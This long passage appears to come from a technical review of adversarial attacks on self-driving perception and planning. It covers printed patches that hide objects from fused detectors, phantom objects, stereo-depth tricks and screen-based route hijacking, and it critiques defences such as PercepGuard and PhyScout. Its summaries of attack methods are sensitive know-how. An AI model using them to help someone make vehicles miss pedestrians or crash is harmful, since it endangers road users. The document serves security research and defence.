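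The team therefore tested two kinds of patch on nuScenes recordings. One lay on the road and was meant to hide any nearby objects, and the other was on a particular object. The last row shows BEVFormer, which uses only cameras.

| Detector | mAP, clean / patch on road | Object's score, clean / patch on object |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 / 0.353 | 0.712 / 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 / 0.553 | 0.714 / 0.219 |
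| TransFusion | 0.758 / 0.759 | 0.655 / 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 / 0.808 | 0.658 / 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 / 0.862 | 0.894 / 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 / 0.716 | 0.734 / 0.177 |
| BEVFormer | 0.519 / 0.514 | 0.955 / 0.095 |

The patch on the road seriously degraded the two BEVFusion detectors but had almost no effect on the others. The patch on the object worked against all of them, cutting the fused detectors' average score from 0.728 to 0.156. The fused detectors kept about 21% of their clean score, compared with 10% for BEVFormer, so the untouched lidar data seem to have helped a little.

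This is strong evidence that a network can give the camera too much weight, but all six detectors combined data or features, so it doesn't cover every kind of fusion. In a system that merges finished detections and accepts an object from any one sensor, a camera patch would leave the lidar's detection in place. The road patch also applied to a stationary car, for example at a junction, so it didn't have to work across changing views.

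For a physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed people with and without a printed patch, in positions that matched those of pedestrians in 30 nuScenes frames. They replaced the front camera's images with these photos and kept the original lidar data. With the patch, the pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. This substitution is reasonable because a flat patch should hardly change the lidar data, but no single vehicle recorded both the patch and the lidar scan.

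Radar seems to have even less influence than lidar in detectors that combine it with cameras. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five camera-radar models, two that detect objects and three that estimate distance. The tests used blur and lens distortion instead of patches, and altered only one sensor at a time. The figures below are for CRN, the more accurate of the two object detectors. The clean scores differ between the camera and radar tests, so only the relative changes are comparable.

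| Change to the data | CRN's mAP, before / after | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Strong blur in the front camera | 0.473 / 0.353 | 25% |
| Strong lens distortion in the front camera | 0.473 / 0.366 | 23% |
| 70% of radar points removed | 0.575 / 0.559 | 3% |
| 50% more radar points, all false | 0.575 / 0.537 | 7% |
| Radar distances wrong by 200% | 0.575 / 0.530 | 8% |

The 25% loss may understate the effect on the view ahead. A nuScenes car has six cameras, and the team altered only the front one. Five of the seven kinds of blur brought CRN's score to nearly the same level, 0.353 or 0.354. That would make sense if the detector was missing nearly everything in front and the remaining score came from the other five cameras.

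Zhou and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the way these models use radar. Radar returns are sparse, so the models typically find candidate objects in the image first and keep only the radar points that match them. This protects against false radar points, but radar then can't recover an object that the camera has missed. Such a detector is accurate in normal conditions, but radar gives it little protection against an attack on the camera.

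### One object against several sensors

Fusion rests on the assumption that at least one sensor will be right. Cao, Wang and colleagues challenged this with objects whose shape affects both camera and lidar, such as a traffic cone that looked slightly worn or broken. The shape kept the object itself from being detected, whereas Tu and colleagues' rooftop object hid the car beneath it.

Researchers tested three types of adversarial object on the fusion software in Baidu's Apollo and Autoware.AI, using 100 recorded scenes for each type. The objects went undetected in more than 91% of cases. Objects designed against one system and tested on another went undetected about 75% of the time. A vehicle's real lidar failed to detect a 3D-printed version in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature scene, the object went undetected by both lidar and camera at 85–90% of 20 random positions. In a simulator, a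 car driven by Apollo hit an adversarial traffic cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

These results undermine the table's rule of multiplying miss rates. If two sensors each miss an object 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it 81% of the time. If one shape causes both errors under the same conditions, the figure can be as high as 90%. The attack required full knowledge of the fusion software and a specially shaped object instead of a sticker. A separate emergency brake that uses radar or ultrasonic sensors might prevent the crash. Cao and colleagues reply that such brakes often fail, citing a study in which they failed to prevent 60% of crashes.

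Adding radar doesn't necessarily restore the guarantee. In 2024, Zhu, Miao and colleagues reported the first attack on camera, lidar and radar together. On a real test vehicle, two small objects kept the combined system from detecting a car ahead, and tests with Apollo showed that this could lead to a collision. The attack only has to weaken the car's radar echo below a certain threshold, because radar software discards echoes below that level to avoid reporting background noise.

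The attacker again needed full knowledge of the fusion system and control over the place and conditions. The objects' positions and angles also matter, which makes this attack much harder than putting a sticker on a sign. An ordinary printed pattern that fools a camera shouldn't be expected to fool lidar and radar too.

### False objects that match

An attack that makes a false object appear has to pass the check between sensors. In 2022, a group at Duke University introduced the frustum attack, which does this by injecting false points into the lidar data. A camera shows an object's direction but only roughly its distance. The region of space behind a box in the image is a widening pyramid with its tip cut off, called a frustum. False points inside a real car's frustum line up with that car in the image, even if they are much nearer or farther away than the car.

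Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that an attack that falsifies an object's distance worked across six designs, including three kinds of camera-lidar fusion, and that three specialized defences failed to detect it. The camera's evidence concerns the object's direction, so a fusion rule that checks only whether boxes overlap in the image can't catch an error in distance.

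Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated a more ambitious attack that gives both the camera and lidar false evidence of an object. They added a picture of a car or pedestrian to each camera image and a matching cluster of points to the lidar data, placing the phantom object 20 to 40 metres ahead. The detector reported the phantom in 342 of 400 KITTI scenes (85.5%), with 88% success for cars and 83% for pedestrians.

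The researchers edited the recordings directly, so they did not test whether an attacker could produce both signals at the right place and time. The detector they used, PointPillars, was originally designed for lidar data alone, and the false points came from real objects in other scenes. The attack may therefore have succeeded so often mainly because the detector recognizes realistic lidar points, with the camera contributing little.

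### Two cameras as a distance sensor

Some vehicles measure distance with a stereo camera, two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures the shift between them, called the disparity. The distance is

Z = f × B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and d is the disparity. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 12 centimetres apart, a car 10 metres away has a disparity of 12 pixels.

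A repeating pattern makes stereo matching ambiguous because one stripe looks like the next. If a car is 10 metres away and the correct disparity is 12 pixels, matching the wrong stripe could give 8 pixels, which places the car at 15 metres, or 16 pixels, which places it at 7.5 metres. The same 4-pixel error moves the car 5 metres farther away or 2.5 metres closer.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, exploited this without adversarial machine learning. Their attack made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were when viewed through one commercial stereo camera. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. At 30 frames a second, that is 15 frames, more than the highest hit count in the tracker settings discussed earlier. They also tested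 the attack in the CARLA simulator at up to 40 km/h.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and part of the vehicle then seemed closer than it was. Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause similar errors without an attacker. The researchers' proposed defence checks how similar the competing matches are and suppresses the distance estimate when the match is ambiguous.

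Two cameras aren't independent sources for a fusion rule, because one pattern can distort the distance calculated by comparing their images. Lidar measures distance differently and could reveal the error, but a system that combines the two still has to determine which measurement to use. Bhupathiraju and colleagues included one stereo-lidar model in their tests.

### From open models to cars on the road

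Vehicles in service differ widely in their sensors. Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi system, as presented in August 2024, has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of microphones. Tesla's driver-assistance system relies on cameras, and the company announced in 2021 that new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America would no longer have radar. Results on camera-lidar fusion do not directly apply to a car without lidar, and a hiding attack on such a car has to defeat fewer kinds of sensor.

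Published attack rates may be a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed against a robotaxi, even one with all three sensors. Researchers mostly test open software such as Apollo, or research models trained on public recordings. Robotaxi companies don't publish their full rules for combining sensors, using maps or triggering emergency braking, and the table of rules shows that such choices can strongly affect the outcome.

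Differences in sensors and data matter too. Tu and colleagues' rooftop object hid 43.2% of cars in XENITH when they designed it on that dataset, but only 14.2% when they designed it on KITTI. On KITTI, the rate fell from 32.8% to 12.6% when they designed the object on XENITH instead. They used the same type of detector throughout, so an attack can lose more than half of its effect when only the recordings and training data change.

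## Checking consistency over time to detect attacks

A car with only cameras can't check them against another kind of sensor, but it can compare each frame with earlier ones. The tracker already does this to filter out errors. The same comparison can reveal an attack, because real objects don't vanish in open view, turn from cars into people, or move in ways that objects of their type never do.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes one monitor that flags any object that keeps appearing and disappearing in successive frames. Another learns how labels usually change over time and the usual size of bounding boxes in each part of the image. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) applies the idea to lidar and reports a 98% success rate in detecting false cars injected into the data.

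### Does this person move like a car?

Suppose a pattern on the back of the hatchback makes the detector label it a person. The detected box is still wider than a person's, and it stays near the centre of the image while the car behind follows at 40 mph. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, a defence that checks for this kind of mismatch. A small recurrent network predicts the type of object from the position, height and width of each box in a track. If the prediction differs from the detector's label after at least five frames, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

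The team gives the delay as 0.17 seconds, assuming 30 frames a second. But the training and test videos had five frames a second, so five frames spanned one second. Whether boxes from 0.17 seconds of video contain enough motion is untested.

On BDD100K, a public collection of dashcam videos, PercepGuard raised false alarms for 5% of objects. It caught at least 99.6% of simulated attacks that caused cars to be classified as people but didn't try to evade PercepGuard. When the attacker also reshaped the cars' bounding boxes to resemble a person's, detection fell to 85.7% with the largest patch and to 42% when the attacker could alter most of the scene, as with a very powerful projector.

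Adding the car's own speed and the object's relative speed made evasion much harder, because a pedestrian can't keep pace with a car going 40 mph. In CARLA, this version caught 99.4% of the evasive patch attacks and 97% of the large-area ones, with false alarms for about 8% of objects. When the attacker also falsified the speed sensor's readings, it caught only 85% of the evasive patch attacks.

The team also drove behind a pickup truck that had a monitor on its back or images projected onto it, and PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. The two it missed were at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), by another team, reports a less favourable result for PercepGuard, an F1 score of 0.781 on 147 attacked sequences. F1 accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. Detecting 99% of attacks with 5% false alarms would give an F1 of about 0.97 on equal numbers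 of clean and attacked sequences.

PercepGuard can't check a hidden object, because an object without boxes has no sequence to classify.

### Looking where the object should be

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) checks the image itself instead. It picks out small distinctive points, such as corners, and calculates their positions in space from successive frames. It then predicts where each point should appear in the next frame and measures the error.

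If the hatchback's box suddenly disappears, PhyScout looks for the car's points at their predicted positions. If the points are still there, the car is too, so PhyScout raises an alarm. It also raises an alarm if the label changes but the points don't. PhyScout can detect a phantom because the points inside its box belong to the background and don't fit the phantom's supposed distance. Two further checks look for false changes in the vehicle's own position.

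The team tested all five checks in CARLA with Apollo by falsifying Apollo's internal data partway through a drive. PhyScout detected each attack within 55 to 75 milliseconds, while Apollo needed 208 milliseconds to turn false data into a driving command. In a physical test, a small robot vehicle drove towards stop signs from 5 metres away at 1 metre a second. PhyScout flagged every adversarial sign and no clean ones. However, the clean runs add up to at most about five minutes of driving.

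Real detectors also lose objects when there is no attack. YOLO v5, for example, often missed Wang and colleagues' clean stop sign at long range. If PhyScout worked on such raw detections, it would probably raise many false alarms, because the sign's points would still be visible each time its box disappeared.

### Comparing and repairing

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) presents ADAV, which tries to remove the patch as well as detect it. ADAV compares YOLOv5's full output with its output from half a second earlier. If the difference exceeds a threshold, ADAV traces which pixels contributed most to the change, covers them with a neutral colour and runs the detector again. It stores the repaired output for later comparisons.

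Mu tested ADAV on 100 BDD100K videos and on copies with a digital patch added. For large patches, ADAV flagged 95% of attacked frames, 83% of its alarms were correct, and its overall accuracy was 88%. These figures imply that it also flagged nearly one clean frame in five, although its speed on clean video suggests a lower rate. For smaller patches, it flagged only 52% of attacked frames.

| | No defence | ADAV |
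|---|---|---|
| mAP, attacked video | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| mAP, clean video | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Frames per second, attacked video | 63 | 20 |
| Frames per second, clean video | 63 | 56 |

ADAV assumes that the first half-second is clean, and it stores the output of every frame it doesn't flag. As a real car approaches a sign, a patch on the sign looks small at first and gradually grows in the camera's view, so ADAV may miss it early on and store the attacked output as clean. Half a second later, it would compare one attacked frame with another and find little difference. In Mu's videos, the patch appeared suddenly, which makes the change easier to detect.

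### Overlapping cameras and successive frames

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested three attacks, none of them a printed pattern, on Transfuser and Interfuser, two research systems that turn sensor data directly into driving commands. One attack imitated the blur that occurs when sound waves disturb a camera's stabilizer, another added the coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference, and the third digitally added faint noise that makes detectors report objects that aren't there.

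They ran the attacks in CARLA at 20 frames a second, altering only the camera images. The driving score below is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic offence. The interference and ghost-object rows show the strongest versions of those attacks.

| System and attack | No attack | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser, blur | 100 | 0.1 | 18 | 36 |
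| Transfuser, interference | 100 | 0.3 | 100 | 22 |
| Transfuser, ghost objects | 100 | 5 | 22 | 60 |
| Interfuser, blur | 74 | 1.5 | 26 | 70 |
| Interfuser, interference | 74 | 60 | 13 | 100 |
| Interfuser, ghost objects | 74 | 50 | 35 | 42 |

The scores come from one 1.1-kilometre route and vary a good deal by chance. Interfuser even scored higher with interference in every 11th frame than with no attack. But continuous blur clearly stopped both systems from driving safely.

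The team's detector, AD², takes two successive frames from each of three cameras with overlapping views. One part of the network compares the cameras' views, another compares the two frames, and a final layer labels the current images as clean or as one of the three attacks. It labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 clean ones, and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample.

This is weaker evidence for consistency checking than it seems. In some test samples, both frames were attacked, so the attack caused no sudden change between them. In others, the attack had just ended, so the frames differed sharply but the correct label was "clean". To get both right, AD² must have learned to recognise blur, coloured strips and ghost-object noise. It was trained on the same three attacks it was tested on, so its perfect score is little evidence that it would detect a printed pattern that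 wasn't in its training data.

### When the attack is consistent too

Temporal checks work against attacks whose effects vary from frame to frame. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports that Sparse4D-v3, a detector that combines frames over time, filtered out older attacks of this kind on pedestrian detection, but not a new pattern that suppressed detection consistently. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), driving models that combine vision and language failed for six to eight frames in a row on average, so requiring three to five frames to agree wouldn't have removed those errors.

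A false path can also be plausible. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts boxes slightly to mislead the prediction module. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes because the objects kept their correct labels and still moved like cars, leaving no mismatch to detect.

If an attack hides an object from the start, a consistency check has no earlier detection to compare against. In 2025 tests by Cao and colleagues, a car drove towards a person with a printed patch on their chest, and the detector missed the person throughout the filmed approach. It reliably detected the same person with a blank sheet of paper in place of the patch. The videos covered only close range, so they don't show whether a detector would have found the person earlier.

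Many printed patterns fail at long range, so a detector may find the sign from far away and then lose it as the car approaches, which a consistency check can flag. But Wang and colleagues' redesigned stop-sign attack worked from the distance at which YOLO v5 began to find a clean sign in most frames. The attacks most likely to prevent braking may therefore produce the least inconsistency for a check to find.

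A check within a single frame avoids this problem. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* compares the detector's boxes with the outlines drawn by a segmentation model, which marks the pixels belonging to each object. Even when an attack on one model also damaged the other, the two tended to make different errors. For each of the 30 model pairs tested, the check rated an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one at least 85% of the time. But the attacker targeted only one model in each pair, and might do better by targeting both.

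### Attackers who know about the check

*FlyTrap* (2025) is the clearest independent test of defences against attackers who plan for them. In it, a person uses a patterned umbrella to mislead a drone that is following them. The tests included PercepGuard and *VOGUES*, a defence by Muller, Man and colleagues that checks whether an object's parts, such as a person's limbs, fit its label and movement.

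| Defence and test | Attack ignores defence | Attack allows for defence |
|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard, original test, boxes only | 100% detected | 85.7% detected |
| PercepGuard, drones | 60.7% detected | 2.8% detected |
| VOGUES, drones | 88.8% detected | 52.4% detected |
| PhyScout, original test | All detected | Limited attempts failed |
| ADAV | 95% of frames flagged | Not tested |
| AD² | 100% detected | Not tested |

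The drone version of PercepGuard didn't use speed data, although that data had made evasion much harder in the original tests. VOGUES detected about half of the adapted attacks, but it also raised a false alarm for an ordinary umbrella 66.3% of the time. A third defence, VisionGuard, checks for unusual changes in the vehicle's own motion. It missed the attack at every threshold.

Xu and colleagues tried to defeat PhyScout by increasing its prediction error. They had to move more than 62% of the points in an image to affect the result, and small optimized patches had little effect. But PhyScout's check for hidden objects uses only the points on the object, and a single patch could cover most of those. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *PhySense* that their consistency check resisted attackers who knew about it.

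### Seventy-two alarms an hour

Attacks are rare, so even a check with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. At 20 frames a second, a car processes 72,000 frames an hour. A check that wrongly flags 0.1% of them raises 72 false alarms an hour. If the car meets one attack in 1,000 hours of driving, it will have 72,000 false alarms for each attack.

Published tests are usually too small to rule out such a rate. AD² raised no false alarms in 1,780 independent clean samples, but its true rate could still be as high as 0.17% at the 95% confidence level, or about 120 alarms an hour. PercepGuard's 5% false-alarm rate is per track, not per frame. The tracking part of BDD100K has about 80 objects in each 40-second video, so checking all of them would produce about four false alarms per video, or more than 360 an hour. Checking only objects near the car's path would reduce this considerably.

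A common remedy is to respond only after several alarms in a row. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) bases this number on the tracker's reserved age, R, on the grounds that shorter attacks wouldn't delete a track. If false alarms are independent, this makes false responses far rarer. But glare or heavy rain can cause false alarms in many neighbouring frames. The third column below assumes that each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, so the same 72 flagged frames form about seven groups.

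| Alarms required in a row | False alarms an hour, independent | False alarms an hour, clustered | Extra distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 7.2 | 0 m |
| 2 | 0.07 | 6.5 | 0.7 m |
| 3 | 0.00007 | 5.8 | 1.3 m |
| 10 | Practically 0 | 2.8 | 6.0 m |
| 20 | Practically 0 | 1.0 | 12.7 m |

The last column assumes the check flags every attacked frame. If it flags 95% of them independently, it needs 36 frames on average to reach 20 alarms in a row. The car travels 24 metres in that time, more than the 15 metres it needs to stop under hard braking. Requiring many alarms also lets short attacks through. Jia and colleagues' tracker hijacking needed only two or three frames, so a rule that requires ten alarms would miss it even if the check flagged every attacked frame.

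### What the car can do after an alarm

Man and colleagues recommend that PercepGuard alert the planner to a suspicious object rather than make the planner ignore it. If the alarm is false, an object flagged as a car misclassified as a person may be a real person.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the controller ignore the command produced by the false data. That would prevent needless braking for a phantom, but if the consistency check wrongly flags real data as an attack, it could also cancel braking for a real pedestrian. If the attack has hidden a car, ignoring the command isn't enough, because the controller still needs a safe command to use instead.

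Keeping the current speed can also be the wrong response. In a case study from *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024), an attack changed the label of the car ahead to a stop sign, and a driving system based on a language model kept its speed. That was reasonable because only the label was wrong, but it would have been dangerous if the attack had hidden an obstacle.

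When an object seems to have vanished, the planner can keep the object's last reliable track for longer and slow down gently while other sensors check the area. Slowing from 30 mph at 1 m/s² for two seconds reduces the distance needed for a hard stop from 15 metres to 11, and delays the car slightly if the alarm is false. But at 72 alarms an hour, the car would slow down almost every minute.

ADAV's repair does less harm when the alarm is false, since it lowered accuracy on clean video only slightly. But covering a patch can't restore whatever the patch hides.

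Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller that brings the car to a safe stop, but leave this to future work. Stopping in a traffic lane can itself cause a crash, so the controller would need somewhere safe to pull over. The controller would also give attackers an easier target, because any pattern that reliably set off the alarm could stop the car.

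## Testing the whole vehicle, including planners that work directly from video

A pattern that fools a detector or sets off an alarm matters on the road only if it changes how the car drives. To find out whether it does, researchers have to test the complete system and compare its driving with and without the attack.

### Outcome, control and conditions

A system test needs an outcome that matters to road users, such as crossing a stop line, hitting a dummy pedestrian or braking hard when the road is clear. *Dynamic Deception* used a complete stop as the outcome for its stop-sign T-shirts. Researchers should choose the outcome before they see any results. If they measure ten independent outcomes and each has a 5% chance of differing by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will.

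The control is the same drive without the attack. If a car runs a stop sign in 20% of drives when the sign is clean and 50% when it is altered, the attack accounts for the increase of 30 percentage points. A drive with a harmless pattern of the same size is a useful second control.

Tests also have to vary speed and distance. One of the redesigned stop-sign patterns rarely caused violations at 25 mph but always did at 35 mph, so a test at a single speed could have made it look either weak or fully reliable. Tracker settings have to vary for the same reason. Three speeds, three viewing distances and three tracker settings make 27 combinations. Running 30 attacked and 30 clean drives for each would take 1,620 drives, or 270 hours on a test track at ten minutes a drive.

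### What a few runs can rule out

Most studies make far fewer drives. If an attack has a chance p of succeeding in each independent run, the chance of seeing no successes in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a success | Upper limit on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
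| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The 2023 simulator study made 10 drives at each speed, so finding no violations at a given speed is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26%. Pooling the three speeds lowers the limit to 10%, but only if the attack is equally likely to succeed at all of them.

Small samples also leave success rates uncertain. An attack that works in three runs out of three could have a true success rate as low as 37%. The formula also assumes that runs are independent, which 30 passes by the same print on one sunny afternoon are not. Their results are good evidence for that afternoon's conditions but may not hold in rain.

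### Recordings, simulators, small cars and test tracks

In an open-loop test, researchers feed recorded sensor data to the driving software and compare its planned path with the human driver's. The images are real and every run is repeatable, but the software's decisions can't change what the camera captures next. In a closed-loop test they can, so if the car drifts left, its camera captures the next patch from a different angle, and the car may then recover or drift further. Sahu and colleagues consider open-loop tests insufficient because they leave out this feedback.

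Simulators allow cheap closed-loop testing, including tests that end in crashes. But simulated driving differs from real driving, so failures found in simulation may carry over only partly to the physical vehicle. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) surveys these differences. For printed patterns, the camera is an obvious source of difference. For example, a patch that caused missed stops in a simulator had no effect outdoors beyond 12 metres.

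Small robot cars have real cameras and steering, but they travel slowly. Nguyen and colleagues ran theirs at 1 to 2 metres per second with a camera recording 30 frames per second. At 2 metres per second, the camera records 15 frames per metre, while the same camera on a road car at 30 mph would record just over two. The lower speed therefore gives an attack far more frames in which to work, and gives the car's software more chances to correct the error. In most of their tests, the attacker had also already broken into the car's software, whereas someone who only puts up a printed sign has no such access.

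| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | Responses to real images from many scenes | How one error changes later images |
| Simulator | Whole drives, including crashes, at many speeds | Whether a real camera would capture the pattern |
| Small vehicle | Print, camera and steering working together | Behaviour at road speeds with production software |
| Test track | The response of a complete production car | Results from thousands of runs in varied weather |

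A track test also leaves the cause of a failed attack unclear unless the manufacturer gives access to the software. Some tests fall between pure simulation and a track test. *MetAdv* (2025) presents a platform that can link the CARLA simulator to driving software alone, to the hardware it runs on, or to a physical vehicle, and that includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks. A real car in a partly simulated scene has real steering and brakes, but if the simulator also supplies the images, the test still skips printing the attack and capturing it with a camera.

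### Which errors reach the brakes

Testing every attack this way is impractical, so it helps to work out in advance which errors could affect braking. Zhang and colleagues propose a diagram for this, the System Error Propagation Graph, which traces an error from the physical attack through each module and shows the conditions required for it to pass each step.

They grade each error by how precisely the attacker controls it, how large it is and how continuous it is. Low continuity means a single frame, medium means several frames without consistent success, and high means every frame. They also record how close the error is to the vehicle. For camera patches, their main paths are:

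| Error | What it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real object hidden | Misses in every frame, close to the car, no other sensor to correct them | Collision |
| Sign missed or misread | Errors in every frame, no map data, a suitable scene | Traffic violation |
| False object reported | A position close to the car, no other sensor to correct it | Braking |
| Box shifted | Precise control over several frames, no other sensor to correct it | Braking or collision |

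Tracking can raise an error's continuity from medium to high, because the tracker fills the gaps between false detections. This applies to phantom objects and shifted boxes, but an attack that hides an object has to keep the error continuous without the tracker's help.

A falsely detected car some way ahead may not cause hard braking if it seems to be standing still, but the prediction module can forecast an imminent conflict if the car seems to be moving into the vehicle's lane. This takes sustained errors, and one study in the survey found it much harder to mislead prediction for six frames than for one.

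Sensor fusion lets an error through only if the attacked sensor dominates the combined result. Fusion is the least tested step. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in the survey, researchers had evaluated only four with sensor fusion.

Small design choices can also stop an error. Apollo smooths an object's past path before predicting where it will go, and may skip prediction for an object that is barely moving. Researchers have attacked a neural network that Apollo uses only when the object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. An attack that makes a parked car seem to creep forward could therefore work on a research pipeline but have no effect on Apollo.

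Zhang and colleagues also used the diagrams to come up with new attacks. In recorded nuScenes data, they switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker started a new track for the motorcycle and then dropped the car's. The new track was too short for the prediction module to use, so the system had no predicted path for a vehicle right beside it. Because they changed the label directly, the experiment doesn't show that a printed pattern could cause this error at the right moment.

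Two experts independently drew each of the framework's diagrams and then resolved their differences, and 15 researchers reviewed a sample. Nearly all the reviewers found the paths correct, but only 53% approved of how the diagrams handle uncertainty. Because the framework is qualitative, a diagram can reveal a missing condition, such as a map that already lists the sign, but not the probability of a crash. The framework also leaves out end-to-end driving.

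### Planners without explicit tracks

An end-to-end planner is a neural network that turns camera images, and often the car's speed and route, directly into a path. A simple controller then steers the car along that path. The network may learn to represent other cars internally, but it doesn't have to keep a list of tracks, so an attack may not have to last long enough to reach a tracker's hit count or outlast its reserved age.

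Without a separate tracker, one bad frame can change the planned path, but the next clean frame can restore it because there is no false track to persist for two seconds. How long an error must last to push the car off course depends mostly on the car's motion and any memory inside the network. Suppose a false path makes the car accelerate sideways at 2 m/s². At 20 frames a second, the car moves 2.5 millimetres sideways in one frame. To drift 0.9 metres, about the gap between a car and the edge of its lane, it needs 0.95 seconds, or 19 frames. A useful test would therefore apply the attack for 1, 5, 10 and 20 frames and measure how far the car departs from its unattacked course.

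The rest of the software also affects how a vehicle responds to an attack. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested stopping and steering attacks on three complete driving agents in CARLA because it was unclear which parts of an agent keep it safe when an attack misleads its network.

Some cars on the road already plan in roughly this way. Tesla's release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software describe a single end-to-end network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips. A December 2025 Waymo article about its AI describes a model that is also trained end to end but outputs explicit objects and road features, and a separate layer on the vehicle that checks the planned path. The argument about H and R may apply poorly to Tesla's system and only partly to Waymo's, though neither company publishes enough detail to be sure.

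### Choosing the wrong path from a list

Many recent end-to-end planners score a fixed list of candidate paths, sometimes more than 16,000, and follow the one with the highest score. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) attacked four such planners with a method named DERAIL. An attack only has to raise an unsafe path's score slightly above the safe one's, and none of the four planners checked the chosen path afterwards.

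The attack was tested on four planners using NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives, with full access to each planner. Faint noise added to the front camera's image, and fitted to each frame, raised the share of planned paths that led to a collision from 1% to 38% for DiffusionDrive and from 8% to 26% for GTRS-Dense, the most resistant of the four.

Their second test is closer to an attack with a printed pattern. They made one patch for all scenes and digitally pasted it onto vehicles, covering half of each vehicle's bounding box. They also tried a patch with a random texture.

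| Planner | Collisions: clean / random patch / DERAIL patch | "Success": random / DERAIL |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% / 2.2% / 13.6% | 45% / 69% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% / 9.2% / 10.7% | 55% / 61% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% / 2.6% / 9.1% | 48% / 51% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% / 0.7% / 2.9% | 42% / 52% |

The random patch "succeeded" about half the time, although collisions hardly changed. The success rate seems to count any fall in the driving score, however small. In one recording, a random patch lowered GTRS-Aug's score by 0.01% and still had a success rate of 100%. If the test used 67 recordings, as the percentages in the table suggest, the DERAIL patch succeeded against GTRS-Aug in only two more than the random patch did. The DERAIL patch more than tripled that planner's collisions, an effect that the success rates alone don't show.

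The collision figures are open-loop too, meaning that each collision is on a path planned from recorded images that the car never drives. On the road, the planner would produce a new path a fraction of a second later, which might avoid the crash or bring it closer. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend a safety check between the scoring step and the controls. They also describe such planners as already part of commercial systems, but they cite models published by Waymo and Nvidia, which doesn't show that either company's cars run them.

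### Leading a car off its route

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack in a closed loop. The attack, JackZebra, aims to lead the victim vehicle to another destination without a crash. A car with a screen on its back drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim and displays one of a set of patterns, each made to produce a particular steering angle between 18 degrees left and 18 degrees right. Software monitors the victim's response through a rear-facing camera and picks the next pattern to correct any deviation.

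They tested two end-to-end planners, SimLingo and TCP, on 39 routes each in CARLA. A hijacking counted as successful if the victim came within 6 metres of the attacker's destination in time. Each planner was hijacked on 34 routes (87%). Together, 25 of 26 attempts succeeded on routes with one junction and 20 of 26 on routes with three. If the 39 routes were independent, the true rate for each planner would probably lie between 73% and 96%. But the uncertainty is greater than that because the routes came from only 13 starting points, with three routes from each.

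The team also sent the unattacked car along the attacker's routes, to see whether a hijacked car drives normally. The hijacked car braked hard less often, probably because it was following a car that kept a steady distance. It ran two of five stop signs, while the unattacked car ran none. If the attack made no difference, there would still be a 22% chance that the hijacked car committed both violations.

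A more useful control would have been the same lead car with a blank screen, since a planner might follow the car in front anyway. The best evidence that the patterns mattered is that when the screen changed, the victim's steering moved in the intended direction 73% of the time with SimLingo and 78% with TCP, compared with about 50% by chance.

The physical test used a small Donkey Car indoors, with a phone as the attacker's screen. A server ran the TCP driving model and sent steering commands to the car over Wi-Fi. Without a pattern, the car steered almost straight, averaging 1.4 degrees in one room and 0.3 in the other. In the first room, it steered an average of 20.5 degrees left with the left pattern and 13.1 degrees right with the right pattern. The car was always instructed to go straight, so the test had no route for the attacker to hijack. It shows that a screen can steer a real camera-driven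 vehicle, but the evidence for hijacking a whole route comes from simulation.

JackZebra also depends on changing the picture, and the attacker needs access to the internals of the planner or a similar model. A printed pattern on a parked van can't correct the victim's course, so these results don't apply to static images.

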